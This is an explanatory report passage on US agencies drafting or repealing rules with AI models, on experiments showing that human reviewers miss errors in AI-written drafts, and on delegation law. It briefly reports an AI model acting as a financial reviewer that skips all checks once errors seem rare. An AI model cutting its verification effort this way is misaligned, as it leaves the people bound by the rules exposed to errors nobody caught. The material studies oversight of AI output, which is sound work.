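No federal agency is known to have confirmed that a model drafted one of its published regulations. DOGE's claim that a model wrote all of the CFPB's "deregulations" comes closest. If that is true, some of them have probably appeared in the Federal Register, but DOGE's slides do not list any. At HUD, a person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that the records do not show whether the department used SweetREX to write or rescind any rule, and that nobody could tell from the Federal Register either. Atkinson and O'Bryan's detector found no sign of AI drafting in the Register documents they checked.

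No court is known to have struck down a regulation because a model drafted it. In the Hennepin County case, Cooper inferred the use of AI from the citations but ruled on other grounds. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, reports that the National Student Legal Defense Network has alleged in a complaint that the Education Department appears to have used AI to review and answer public comments. The allegation does not concern the drafting of the rule.

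The lack of cases does not mean that model-drafted rules are sound or that agencies are not writing them. A challenger may not know that a model wrote a preamble, and a court, like Cooper's, does not need to settle the question. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on a model should have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked it, as agencies already must for the mathematical models behind their rules. (Whether the law also requires officials to do the reasoning themselves depends partly on the doctrine of delegation.)

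Agencies may also repeal some rules without a comment period. In April 2025 Trump directed agencies to repeal unlawful regulations, and the administration has encouraged them to skip the comment period when a rule is, in its view, plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. SweetREX's first criterion is meant to find rules without a clear basis in their statutes, so some of its findings could lead to such repeals. In Tromsø, the request for comments exposed the invented sources. If an agency skips that step, outsiders will be able to read a model's reasons for deleting a rule only after the agency has repealed it.

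## Experiments on people who approve machine-written drafts

The US plans rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this by giving them machine-written work with known errors and counting how many they find.

### Physicians answering patients

Some US health systems use software that drafts replies to patients' online messages. The physician can edit a draft before sending it and is responsible for it afterwards, much as a director is responsible for a signed rule. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

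For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one fixed all four. Even so, nine in ten said the drafts were trustworthy.

epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. Since they missed about 67% of the errors, they must have edited a flawed draft and left the error in at least a fifth of the time. A director who can show tracked changes on a model's draft has therefore not shown that anyone checked it properly.

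The study was small and had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show how many of these errors physicians would have made without the software. Physicians also use the drafts less in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York City used 19.4% of the drafts, according to computer logs. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. Fewer flawed replies probably reach patients than the simulation implies, but these studies counted uses and edits and did not measure how many errors clinicians caught.

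### Managers, caseworkers and law students

Biro's physicians knew that software had written the drafts. In Porto Alegre, only Rosário knew, and the other councilors might have read the bill more closely if he had told them. Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested a similar idea on managers.

*AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with private-sector managers in human resources or finance. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five job descriptions or budget documents, which contained the same planted errors for all participants. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the drafts, another that a human employee had, and a third that the author was "ALEX-3, an AI employee".

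Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that the label made no statistically significant difference among the 813 managers who gave reliable responses.

The exception was managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Among them, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from an AI tool, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check it. Wiles described their attitude as "it's already not my job". *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that calling the AI an employee lowered the share of accountability for errors that managers assigned to individuals by 9 percentage points and raised the share they assigned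 to the AI by 8. Elish worried that people would be blamed for a machine's failures, but here managers shifted some of the blame for unchecked errors to the AI.

The subgroup finding is tentative. If the subgroup made up 23% of the 813 people, it had fewer than 200 people spread across three groups, and it does not appear in the public part of the registration. The lack of an overall effect is better supported. It suggests that telling approvers that a model wrote a draft will not by itself make them read it more carefully.

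Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied people whose work is closer to government. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps, a federal benefit for poor households. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules, and 94 of them saw a suggested answer from a simulated chatbot beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and decided how many would be wrong, from none to 21.

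Caseworkers got 49% of questions right without suggestions and 76% with suggestions from the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 points. The drop was largest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of caseworkers could answer unaided. A wrong suggestion reduced the number of correct answers to these by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers who could have answered correctly on their own went along with the wrong suggestion.

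Caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was only 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and this did not change noticeably with the chatbot's accuracy. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65% of hard questions correctly when their chatbot was always right.

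Four professors at the University of Minnesota had about 100 law students write memos on an unfamiliar point of property law, some with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and some without. At the end, every student had 20 minutes to revise one of their own memos with Gemini and check its changes. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, whose author had commented on a draft of the study, reports that this rushed revision made many memos slightly worse. Students who had used Gemini from the start wrote better first memos and did better on the next one without it. The professors advised lawyers not to use AI when tired or under artificially tight deadlines, which is when a busy department is most likely to use it.

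### Whether better drafts get worse checking

Polish seems to hide flaws. Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes an experiment the workplace software company ran on 903 office workers, who reviewed a proposal for a self-help website meant to reduce requests for technical support. Some reviewers saw rough notes, and others saw the same proposal after an AI had tidied it up. The proposal had two basic flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by the number of visits instead of the drop in requests.

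Reviewers of the polished version were 22% less likely to notice the missing plan and 15% less likely to notice the wrong measure, even though they spent 62% longer on it. They were also 1.7 times as likely to think the author had put in a lot of effort. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) suggests that readers learned to treat fluent writing as a sign of care because it used to take work, and that they still do now that machines make it almost effortless to produce.

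Two of Atlassian's results are more encouraging. AI polish did not meaningfully change how often managers spotted the flaws, and approvers are usually managers. Marking the polished version as an early draft and asking for feedback also removed nearly all of the polish's effect. However, one company's test of one proposal is limited evidence, and a rule sent to a director for signature will not be marked as an early draft.

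Caseworkers in Gosciak's experiment did not trust the chatbot noticeably more as it became more accurate, so they made fewer mistakes overall. If people who approve AI-drafted rules behave the same way, a stronger model will lead to better rules even if the approvers check drafts no better than before.

People who approve machine-written drafts may check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking is worthwhile and tests the calculation on an AI model acting as a reviewer of financial statements. The model could look up the figures on nine lines of a statement. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes, against 600 for a missed error, so checking everything is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When the researchers told the model the true error rate,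 it generally checked either everything or nothing, and switched at around 4.5%.

A human reviewer is unlikely to switch so abruptly, but has the same incentive. As drafts improve, each hour of checking finds fewer errors, so a sensible reviewer with other work to do eventually stops checking. For a binding rule, this happens too early, because errors mostly harm the people under the rule, such as a landlord who pays an unjustified fine, rather than the reviewer.

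Reviewers can also make a good draft worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once people reviewed it. Reviewers often edited the best models' work back toward the average. An agency that uses a strong model may therefore be worse off with a conscientious reviewer who makes changes without finding errors than with one who changes nothing.

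### From cockpits to Dutch civil servants

Psychologists studied how people rely on automated advice in aviation long before anyone used a chatbot to draft a law. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch a set of gauges for problems in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended what to do. The aid was usually right, but it failed to report some problems and gave wrong advice about others. The gauges were always accurate, so a student who looked at them could catch every mistake.

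Students without the aid noticed 97% of the problems that the aid failed to report, while students with it noticed only 59%. Skitka and colleagues called these misses errors of omission. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, an error of commission. Approving a draft with a fake citation is an error of commission, and failing to consider lodgers because the draft does not mention them is an error of omission.

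The result on omissions is more worrying for rules. The students without the aid did well because they had to look for problems themselves, as an official does when writing a rule from scratch.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts and novices, teams and individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the bias to how people allocate attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling.

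Later studies suggest that this is too pessimistic about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used people recruited online, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in the task. The few that tested experts on familiar work found much weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), US Army cadets at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. But Biro's physicians, who were also experts on familiar work, missed most of the errors. They were reading finished prose, while the cadets had a single answer to accept or reject.

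The best-known experiments in the public sector found no general automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about teachers with the help of a prediction that the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. Other information in the case gave reasons to doubt the prediction. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

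The 904 members of the public in the second experiment deferred more selectively. They followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants alert to such bias. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

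These results conflict with the others less than they first appear to, because the studies measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people deferred equally to a machine and a person, as Wiles did for most managers. Biro and Gosciak measured how often people let a machine's mistakes through. People may defer about equally to finished work from any competent-looking source. If so, a lawyer would be no more careful with a trusted colleague's draft rule than with a model's, and using a model would mainly change how many drafts arrive and how quickly. Selective deference could still matter, since a reviewer who thinks there are too many regulations might accept a tool's recommendation to delete one more readily than its recommendation to keep one, though no one seems to have tested this.

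### Ways to make reviewers catch more

For *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulator again and told some students that they would have to explain and justify their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students held accountable for their response times did not show this improvement.

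The interview is a small case of accountability in Bovens's sense, with one student answering to one interviewer. It worked because the students knew about it beforehand and because it covered accuracy. Zerzan's 30-day target, by contrast, makes the Transportation Department's staff answer for speed. An FDA inspection, in which the inspector can ask a quality manager to explain any step of a procedure, is much closer to the students' interview.

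Paying people to be accurate may not make them check more carefully. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect on their results. Their attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. A department could use this when choosing reviewers, although sceptics may be less likely to volunteer.

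Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one, and the second group accepted more wrong figures. DOGE's deregulation tool also makes disagreeing more work, since officials have to write a justification only when they disagree with it. A fairer design would require the same effort for either answer, or ask for a written reason only when the official accepts the tool's finding.

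Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an imperfect AI. Some had to make their own choice first, and others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI presented its answer with an explanation. Participants least liked the designs that helped them most.

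Before opening a draft rule, the lawyer could spend ten minutes listing who should be covered, what exceptions there should be and which statutes apply. Checking the draft against the list would then show which of these items it omits. Gosciak's results give some reason to expect this to work, since caseworkers who saw a wrong answer first made mistakes on questions they already knew how to answer. However, choosing an ingredient is much simpler than reviewing a regulation, and a lawyer who does not know that lodgers are a category will not list them.

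Software can also point reviewers to suspicious passages. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that, in a field experiment at the consulting company Accenture, a tool that highlights possible errors and omissions in a model's text improved accuracy without adding much time. However, reviewers may stop reading the passages without highlights and miss errors there.

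Planting errors is common in airport security. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, and screeners find out at once whether they spotted them. One reason is that people are bad at finding things that are rarely there. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images but 30% of those that appeared in only 1%. Planted errors make mistakes less rare and let managers measure how many their reviewers catch.

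A department could test reviewers by occasionally adding a fake citation to a draft or removing a necessary definition. It would need a reliable way to undo these changes, since a planted error in the published rule would be worse than most accidental ones. Staff might also learn to find only the kinds of error that managers plant. Fake citations are easy to plant and find, so a program that relied on them could give excellent scores to reviewers who never notice omissions. There seems to be no published trial of whether planted errors improve the review of model-drafted documents.

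### Illustration: four errors and a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer is the most obvious remedy, but the benefit can be disappointing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a draft rule contains four errors and one reviewer has a 0.6 chance of catching each, independently of the others. That reviewer's chance of catching all four is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

If a second, equally good reviewer works independently, both miss a given error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one catches it with probability 0.84. The chance that the pair catch all four errors is 0.84⁴, or about 0.50. A third such reviewer would raise it to 0.77.

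But some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose that two of the four are obvious, such as a citation to a missing study, and each reviewer has a 0.9 chance of catching each of them. The other two are omissions, and each reviewer has a 0.3 chance of catching each of those. The average is still 0.6, but reviewers now tend to miss the same errors.

| Reviewers | Chance of catching all four, errors equally hard | Chance of catching all four, two easy and two hard |
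|---|---|---|
| One | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.77 | 0.43 |

A second reviewer still helps, but two reviewers now have only a 0.25 chance of catching all four errors. If one of the errors involves something neither reviewer knows about, the chance is zero, and adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't change that. Biro's physicians caught one error in three. At that rate, the first method of calculation gives a pair about a 0.10 chance of catching all four, and it would take five physicians to pass 0.50.

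Real reviewers have other reasons to make the same mistakes, since they read the same text, with the same confident wording and gaps. Beck and colleagues cite research on data labeling that found people's errors are more systematic when they correct a machine's suggestions and more random when they start from scratch. Agreement between two such reviewers can therefore look like confirmation when the draft has misled both.

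Reviewers also rely on one another, as the lawyer and the director in the housing department did. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt found that two-person crews in the flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss problems and follow wrong advice. Krass reports that in the Wiles experiment, 98% of one group of managers asked for a further review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

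Two people who read a draft without seeing each other's comments would be more independent than people who sign it one after another. People with different knowledge help more, because they make different mistakes. A lawyer might miss the lodgers, but a tenants' adviser would look for them first. Public consultation works partly for this reason, as the university staff in Tromsø showed.

A second model can add some of the same variety. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a department cannot tell how much time its staff would waste on them. Even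 so, running several models over a draft costs very little compared with a lawyer's time, and would leave the lawyer free to think about what is missing.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that governments should stop treating a human reviewer as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions or advice. Green argues from research on automation bias and related problems that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies then do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use flawed and controversial tools without fixing them. The vendor and the agency can blame the human in charge, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

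DOGE's slides promised that staff would make all the decisions, which made the tool look safer than a 12-minute review of public comments could make it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a milder form of the same approach by calling for the people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent this bias, awareness will not help much.

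Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the task and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green was writing mainly about algorithms that score or sort people, such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial. The argument is a little weaker for drafting, because an approver can read every word of a rule and check it against the law, while a judge usually cannot see how the software reached a risk score. The experiments also show that reviewers are far from useless, and that some do better when they have to explain themselves. But reading a rule takes time, and Green's demand for evidence applies fully to an agency that has cut that time without testing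 whether anyone can still find the errors.

Abandoning human approval would not solve the problem either. Someone has to answer a court's or a committee's questions, and a language model cannot bear consequences. Green's argument is best read as an objection to treating the approver's signature as proof of quality.

### How far this carries over to approving policy

No published experiment appears to have asked officials to approve or reject a rule drafted by a language model. The closest studies examined other questions. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, but they measured how AI affected people's performance on complex tasks, not how well a superior checked the result. The Public Service Research Group's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) drew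 on 37 senior Australian public servants' accounts of how they used AI and expected to use it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested civil servants, but on a decision about individual teachers rather than a rule.

The finding most likely to carry over to regulations is that a competent person who reads a fluent draft will miss a substantial share of its errors. It held for physicians doing their ordinary work, and a regulation is no easier to check than a short reply to a patient, since it is longer and many of its flaws are omissions, which are hard for both people and models to detect.

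The exact rates will not carry over to federal rulemaking. Biro's two-thirds figure comes from 20 physicians and four drafts, and the 16% drop among Wiles's managers comes from one subgroup. Several lawyers and economists and a White House office usually review a federal rule over months, and at least some of these reviewers are specialists who should do better than a student in a flight simulator. That advantage disappears if the agency adopts a schedule like DOGE's. Wiles's managers had 20 minutes for up to five documents, so the experiments are a fairly good guide to what a lawyer could do in half an hour.

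In every experiment, the researchers also knew which drafts were wrong because they had chosen or planted the errors. People who approve policies often have to judge questions with no correct answer, such as whether 12 or 18 hours is a reasonable wait for a suitcase. A reviewer who accepts a model's choice of 18 may have let the model make a decision that nobody considered, even though 18 is not an error. None of these experiments measured this effect.

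An agency could test its own staff fairly easily. It could have a model redraft several rules it has already finalized, then remove an exception from one, add a false statutory reference to another, and give the drafts to lawyers who had not worked on the originals. Half of the lawyers could review them on the new schedule and the other half on the old one. The agency would then know how many errors its review catches, and could give the figures to a court or an inspector general who asked.

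## What delegation law says about adopting a text someone else wrote

People who approve a fluent draft tend to miss many of its mistakes, but courts seldom consider those mistakes when a challenger complains that the wrong person wrote a rule. Judges mostly ask who held the power to adopt the rule and whether that person used it. Delegation means handing that power to someone else, and the law limits it partly so that people bound by a rule can find the official who made it. The law restricts borrowing someone else's words much less. Whether a director who signs a draft written by an AI model has borrowed its words or handed over the decision depends on what the director did before signing, which outsiders can rarely see.

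### Keeping the final say

In 1935 Congress tried to steady the coal industry by letting the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half of the miners agree on working hours that would bind every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down in Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated.

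A language model that drafts a lead-paint rule has no comparable power. Its draft doesn't bind landlords until the director signs it, and the director can change it or throw it away. Legally, an official who keeps that choice usually hasn't delegated any authority, even if they hardly use it.

United States Telecom Association v. FCC (2004) is closer to the problem. A 1996 law required established telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals that would be "impaired" without them, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let state regulators decide where rivals would be impaired. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that the FCC could not do this. An agency may generally delegate a decision to its own staff, but it needs affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it to delegate one to outsiders. It may still ask outsiders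 for facts and advice, but it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions under the guise of taking advice. The court added that a vague claim to final authority does not make such a delegation lawful.

A challenger could use that passage against an official who accepted a hundred of SweetREX's proposed deletions in an afternoon, but would have difficulty proving that the official had handed over the decision. The FCC lost because its own published order gave the decision to the states, and an agency is unlikely to publish an order that gives a decision to an AI tool.

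The Supreme Court was more willing to let an agency rely on outsiders in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and a private nonprofit company estimates each quarter how much the fund needs. If the FCC doesn't change the estimates within 14 days, they count as approved under its rules. Consumers' Research, a conservative group, argued among other things that the FCC had handed a government power to the company. The Court held, six to three, that the FCC was in control, because it appoints the company's board and the company has to follow its rules. The Court also declined to revive the old limits on how much power Congress may give to agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) explains that choice as a way of avoiding more complexity.

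If two weeks of silence can count as the FCC's decision, a director's signature on a model's draft will nearly always make it the director's decision. The argument is slightly weaker for the model's draft, because the company calculates sums under detailed FCC rules, while a model that drafts a housing rule from two lines of instruction also chooses whether to cover lodgers.

The concern about private interest in Carter Coal could also arise with AI-drafted rules. The Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and it also regulates Waymo, the self-driving car company that Google's parent owns. Nobody has shown that Gemini favors Waymo. A manufacturer disadvantaged by a Gemini-drafted rule on self-driving cars would still have a better delegation argument than most challengers, but it would probably also fail because the department signed the rule.

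### Whether the signer decided anything

Judges have also asked whether the official who signed a document actually made the decision. In 1933 Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, signed an order cutting what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what subordinates told him. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order was invalid if this was true. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Subordinates could collect, sift and analyze the evidence, as long as the person who decided then considered it.

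Wallace later testified that he had dipped into the record and read the agents' briefs. The Court declined to examine how much he had read, but in 1938 it overturned the order because he had adopted findings written by the officials who had argued the government's case, and the agents had never had a chance to answer them. It did not require Wallace to write his own findings.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time in 1941. By then, lawyers had questioned Wallace at length about how he studied the record and what he discussed with his staff. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened, because courts should no more examine a cabinet secretary's thinking than a judge's.

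After 1941, officials had a duty to consider what they signed, but challengers had almost no way to find out whether they had. The 1936 ruling also concerned a trial-like hearing that a statute required. For an ordinary regulation, the APA sets a looser requirement, that the agency consider the comments it receives.

In May 2026 a federal judge in New York considered a case in which an official's signature appeared on decisions he had not made. The case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, concerned ending grants rather than making a rule. According to McMahon (2026), DOGE staff sorted the agency's humanities grants with ChatGPT, and DOGE ended more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed in the signature of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and sent them from an address outside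 the agency. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons. He had asked DOGE to spare grants with no link to diversity programs, but added in the same email that "it's your decision".

Reading ChatGPT's reasons would have been enough to raise doubts. It had flagged a history of how the plastics industry won over city officials, with a one-sentence explanation that ended in "#DEI". Under questioning, McDonald agreed that several of the explanations did not hold up.

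McMahon held that the terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no power to make them. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes McMahon as writing that Congress had "conferred no authority on DOGE at all" over these grants. An official who lets outsiders decide may therefore lose in court even if the official signed the decision. But this was an extreme case, because McDonald had said in an email that the decision belonged to somebody else, and an ordinary approver who signs too quickly leaves no such record.

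The government also argued that any discrimination in the sorting was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase (SDNY Blog, *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*), and held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in an official action, they become the government's own. By this reasoning, an agency would struggle to blame the software for a model-drafted rule, and the decision would be the agency's whether or not anyone there had thought about it.

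### Staff summaries and computer forecasts

Senior agency officials do not read 100,000 comments themselves, so courts have had to decide how far they may rely on other people's reading. In National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC (1984), a challenge to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the D.C. Circuit accepted that decision-makers may work from staff summaries, but warned that relying on "severely skewed" summaries could breach the duty to consider the comments. The same reasoning applies readily to a summary written by an AI model. A challenger could call the summary skewed if it favored the side that sent more letters, as Raso suspected Claude's draft baggage rule did.

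The challenger would first need to see the digest, which an agency may leave out of the record as an internal paper, and would then have to show that it severely distorted the comments. A digest that omits one good argument without saying so is also easier to excuse than one that misstates half the comments, although the company that made the argument is no better off.

In Sierra Club v. Costle (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) pollution limits for coal-fired power plants. The agency had used a computer model of the electricity industry to forecast the effects of different limits. The court considered such modeling useful, and often essential, as long as certain "safety valves" stayed in place. The best known is that responsibility for the policy must remain "with the agency rather than the computer". The court also wanted the agency to disclose the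 model's assumptions and data, consider public comments on them, and admit what was uncertain.

People who quote the case for AI drafting tend to leave out its disclosure condition, which is more demanding than the line about the computer. Any agency can satisfy that line by signing. If an agency does not disclose that it used a model, commenters cannot examine its prompt and point out, for example, that it asked only for reasons to delete a rule.

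### Britain's Carltona principle

British law, by contrast, assumes that ministers do not personally decide most of what happens in their name. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a food factory owned by Carltona, and a senior official signed the notice. The company complained that the people to whom Parliament had given the power had never considered the matter. In Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works (1943), the Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's decision. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, relied on the fact that the minister answers to Parliament for the decision, including for having trusted somebody too junior.

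This reasoning does not extend easily to software. A minister can tell Parliament which official made a mistake, and can move or discipline that official. Parliament seems to have thought computers needed separate permission. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for operating it. In 2017 a tax tribunal held that an automated penalty was invalid because no human officer had decided to impose it, and Parliament later passed a law to validate such notices, including those already issued.

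A department would seldom need Carltona to cover the software that drafted an order, because a minister or official signs the order and the principle covers the official. The harder question is how much the signer has to know. In 2005 the Court of Appeal considered a ban that a minister had approved, on the basis of a briefing, on the herbal remedy kava-kava. Government lawyers argued that the law treats a minister as knowing whatever the department's officials know. The court upheld the ban but rejected this argument, holding that the person deciding must know enough to consider everything the law makes essential.

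If a minister cannot borrow a civil servant's knowledge, the minister certainly cannot borrow a chatbot's. Suppose a model drafts a ban and leaves out of its briefing the one study that the law requires the minister to weigh. The order would be open to challenge even though an official had passed it on in good faith. Britain's rule is in this respect a little stricter than America's, because it concerns what reached the decision-maker's desk. It still depends on somebody obtaining the briefing. (Australian judges faced a related puzzle in the Pintarich case, about a tax letter that software had produced.)

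### The presumption of regularity

American courts assume that officials followed the proper process and gave their real reasons. Under this presumption of regularity, as Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right*, judges accept an agency's account of how and why it reached a decision and what it relied on, and they normally refuse to let challengers search its files or question its staff to test that account. Judges do not assume that the decision was reasonable or lawful.

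There are good reasons for this presumption. Agencies make so many decisions that they would be paralyzed if every small slip led to a trial about who read what. The presumption also respects the work of career staff and keeps judges out of political quarrels. Until recently, it rested on a fair assumption about how agencies worked, since a long and careful preamble was good evidence that someone had spent a long time on it.

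To overcome the presumption, a challenger needs clear evidence that something went wrong. According to Kranz, courts may look at public statements that contradict the official reason, documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, unusual speed, and objections or resignations by career staff. If the evidence is strong enough, a judge can order the agency to complete its record, or can let lawyers question officials under oath. The threshold is unclear. Gavoor and Platt, in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, describe the presumption as imprecise and find that courts apply it in varying ways.

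Some evidence of this kind already exists for AI drafting. HUD's released records include DOGE's timetable, and meeting notes quote the Transportation Department's general counsel as wanting rules that were "good enough". Both concern plans, so a landlord who challenges a particular HUD rule would have to connect the plan to that rule, and the Federal Register does not show that connection. At HHS, the grant notices themselves cited nonexistent articles, but those citations do not show whether AI wrote the rest.

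The humanities plaintiffs got much further, but they relied on discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, and other plaintiffs may not get it. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record. None mentioned AI or explained who had chosen the grants or how. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that nobody could review a decision from that record, ordered the government to fill the gaps, and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the use of ChatGPT came out.

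This fits an exception from Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971). Challengers need a strong showing of bad faith before they can question officials who recorded their findings when they made the decision. If the officials recorded no findings, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision.

A language model can write findings for any decision in seconds. DOGE asked ChatGPT for only one line per grant. If it had asked for two pages of plausible reasons, the record might have looked complete, and the judge would have had less reason to examine how the decisions were actually made.

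### Whether the law requires a person to reason

Ascher and Lewis argue that existing law requires substantive human involvement in making a rule. They use Sierra Club v. Costle and similar cases about mathematical models to argue that an agency must explain how it chose, prompted and checked an AI model. They consider it arbitrary and capricious to approve the output of an error-prone tool without that explanation.

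Ascher and Lewis also argue that when Congress required agencies to consider comments and give reasons, it expected somebody to work through the problem. An official who approves a machine's choice after a few minutes has skipped that step, and the reasons in the preamble may be "contrived". The word recalls Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), in which the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was a pretext.

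An official with an "unalterably closed mind" cannot lawfully decide, but Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has met that standard. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines an agency instructing a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give an employee the same order, but the employee may develop doubts while writing the replies. Such a prompt, if a court ever saw it, would be better evidence of a closed mind than most challengers have had against a human official.

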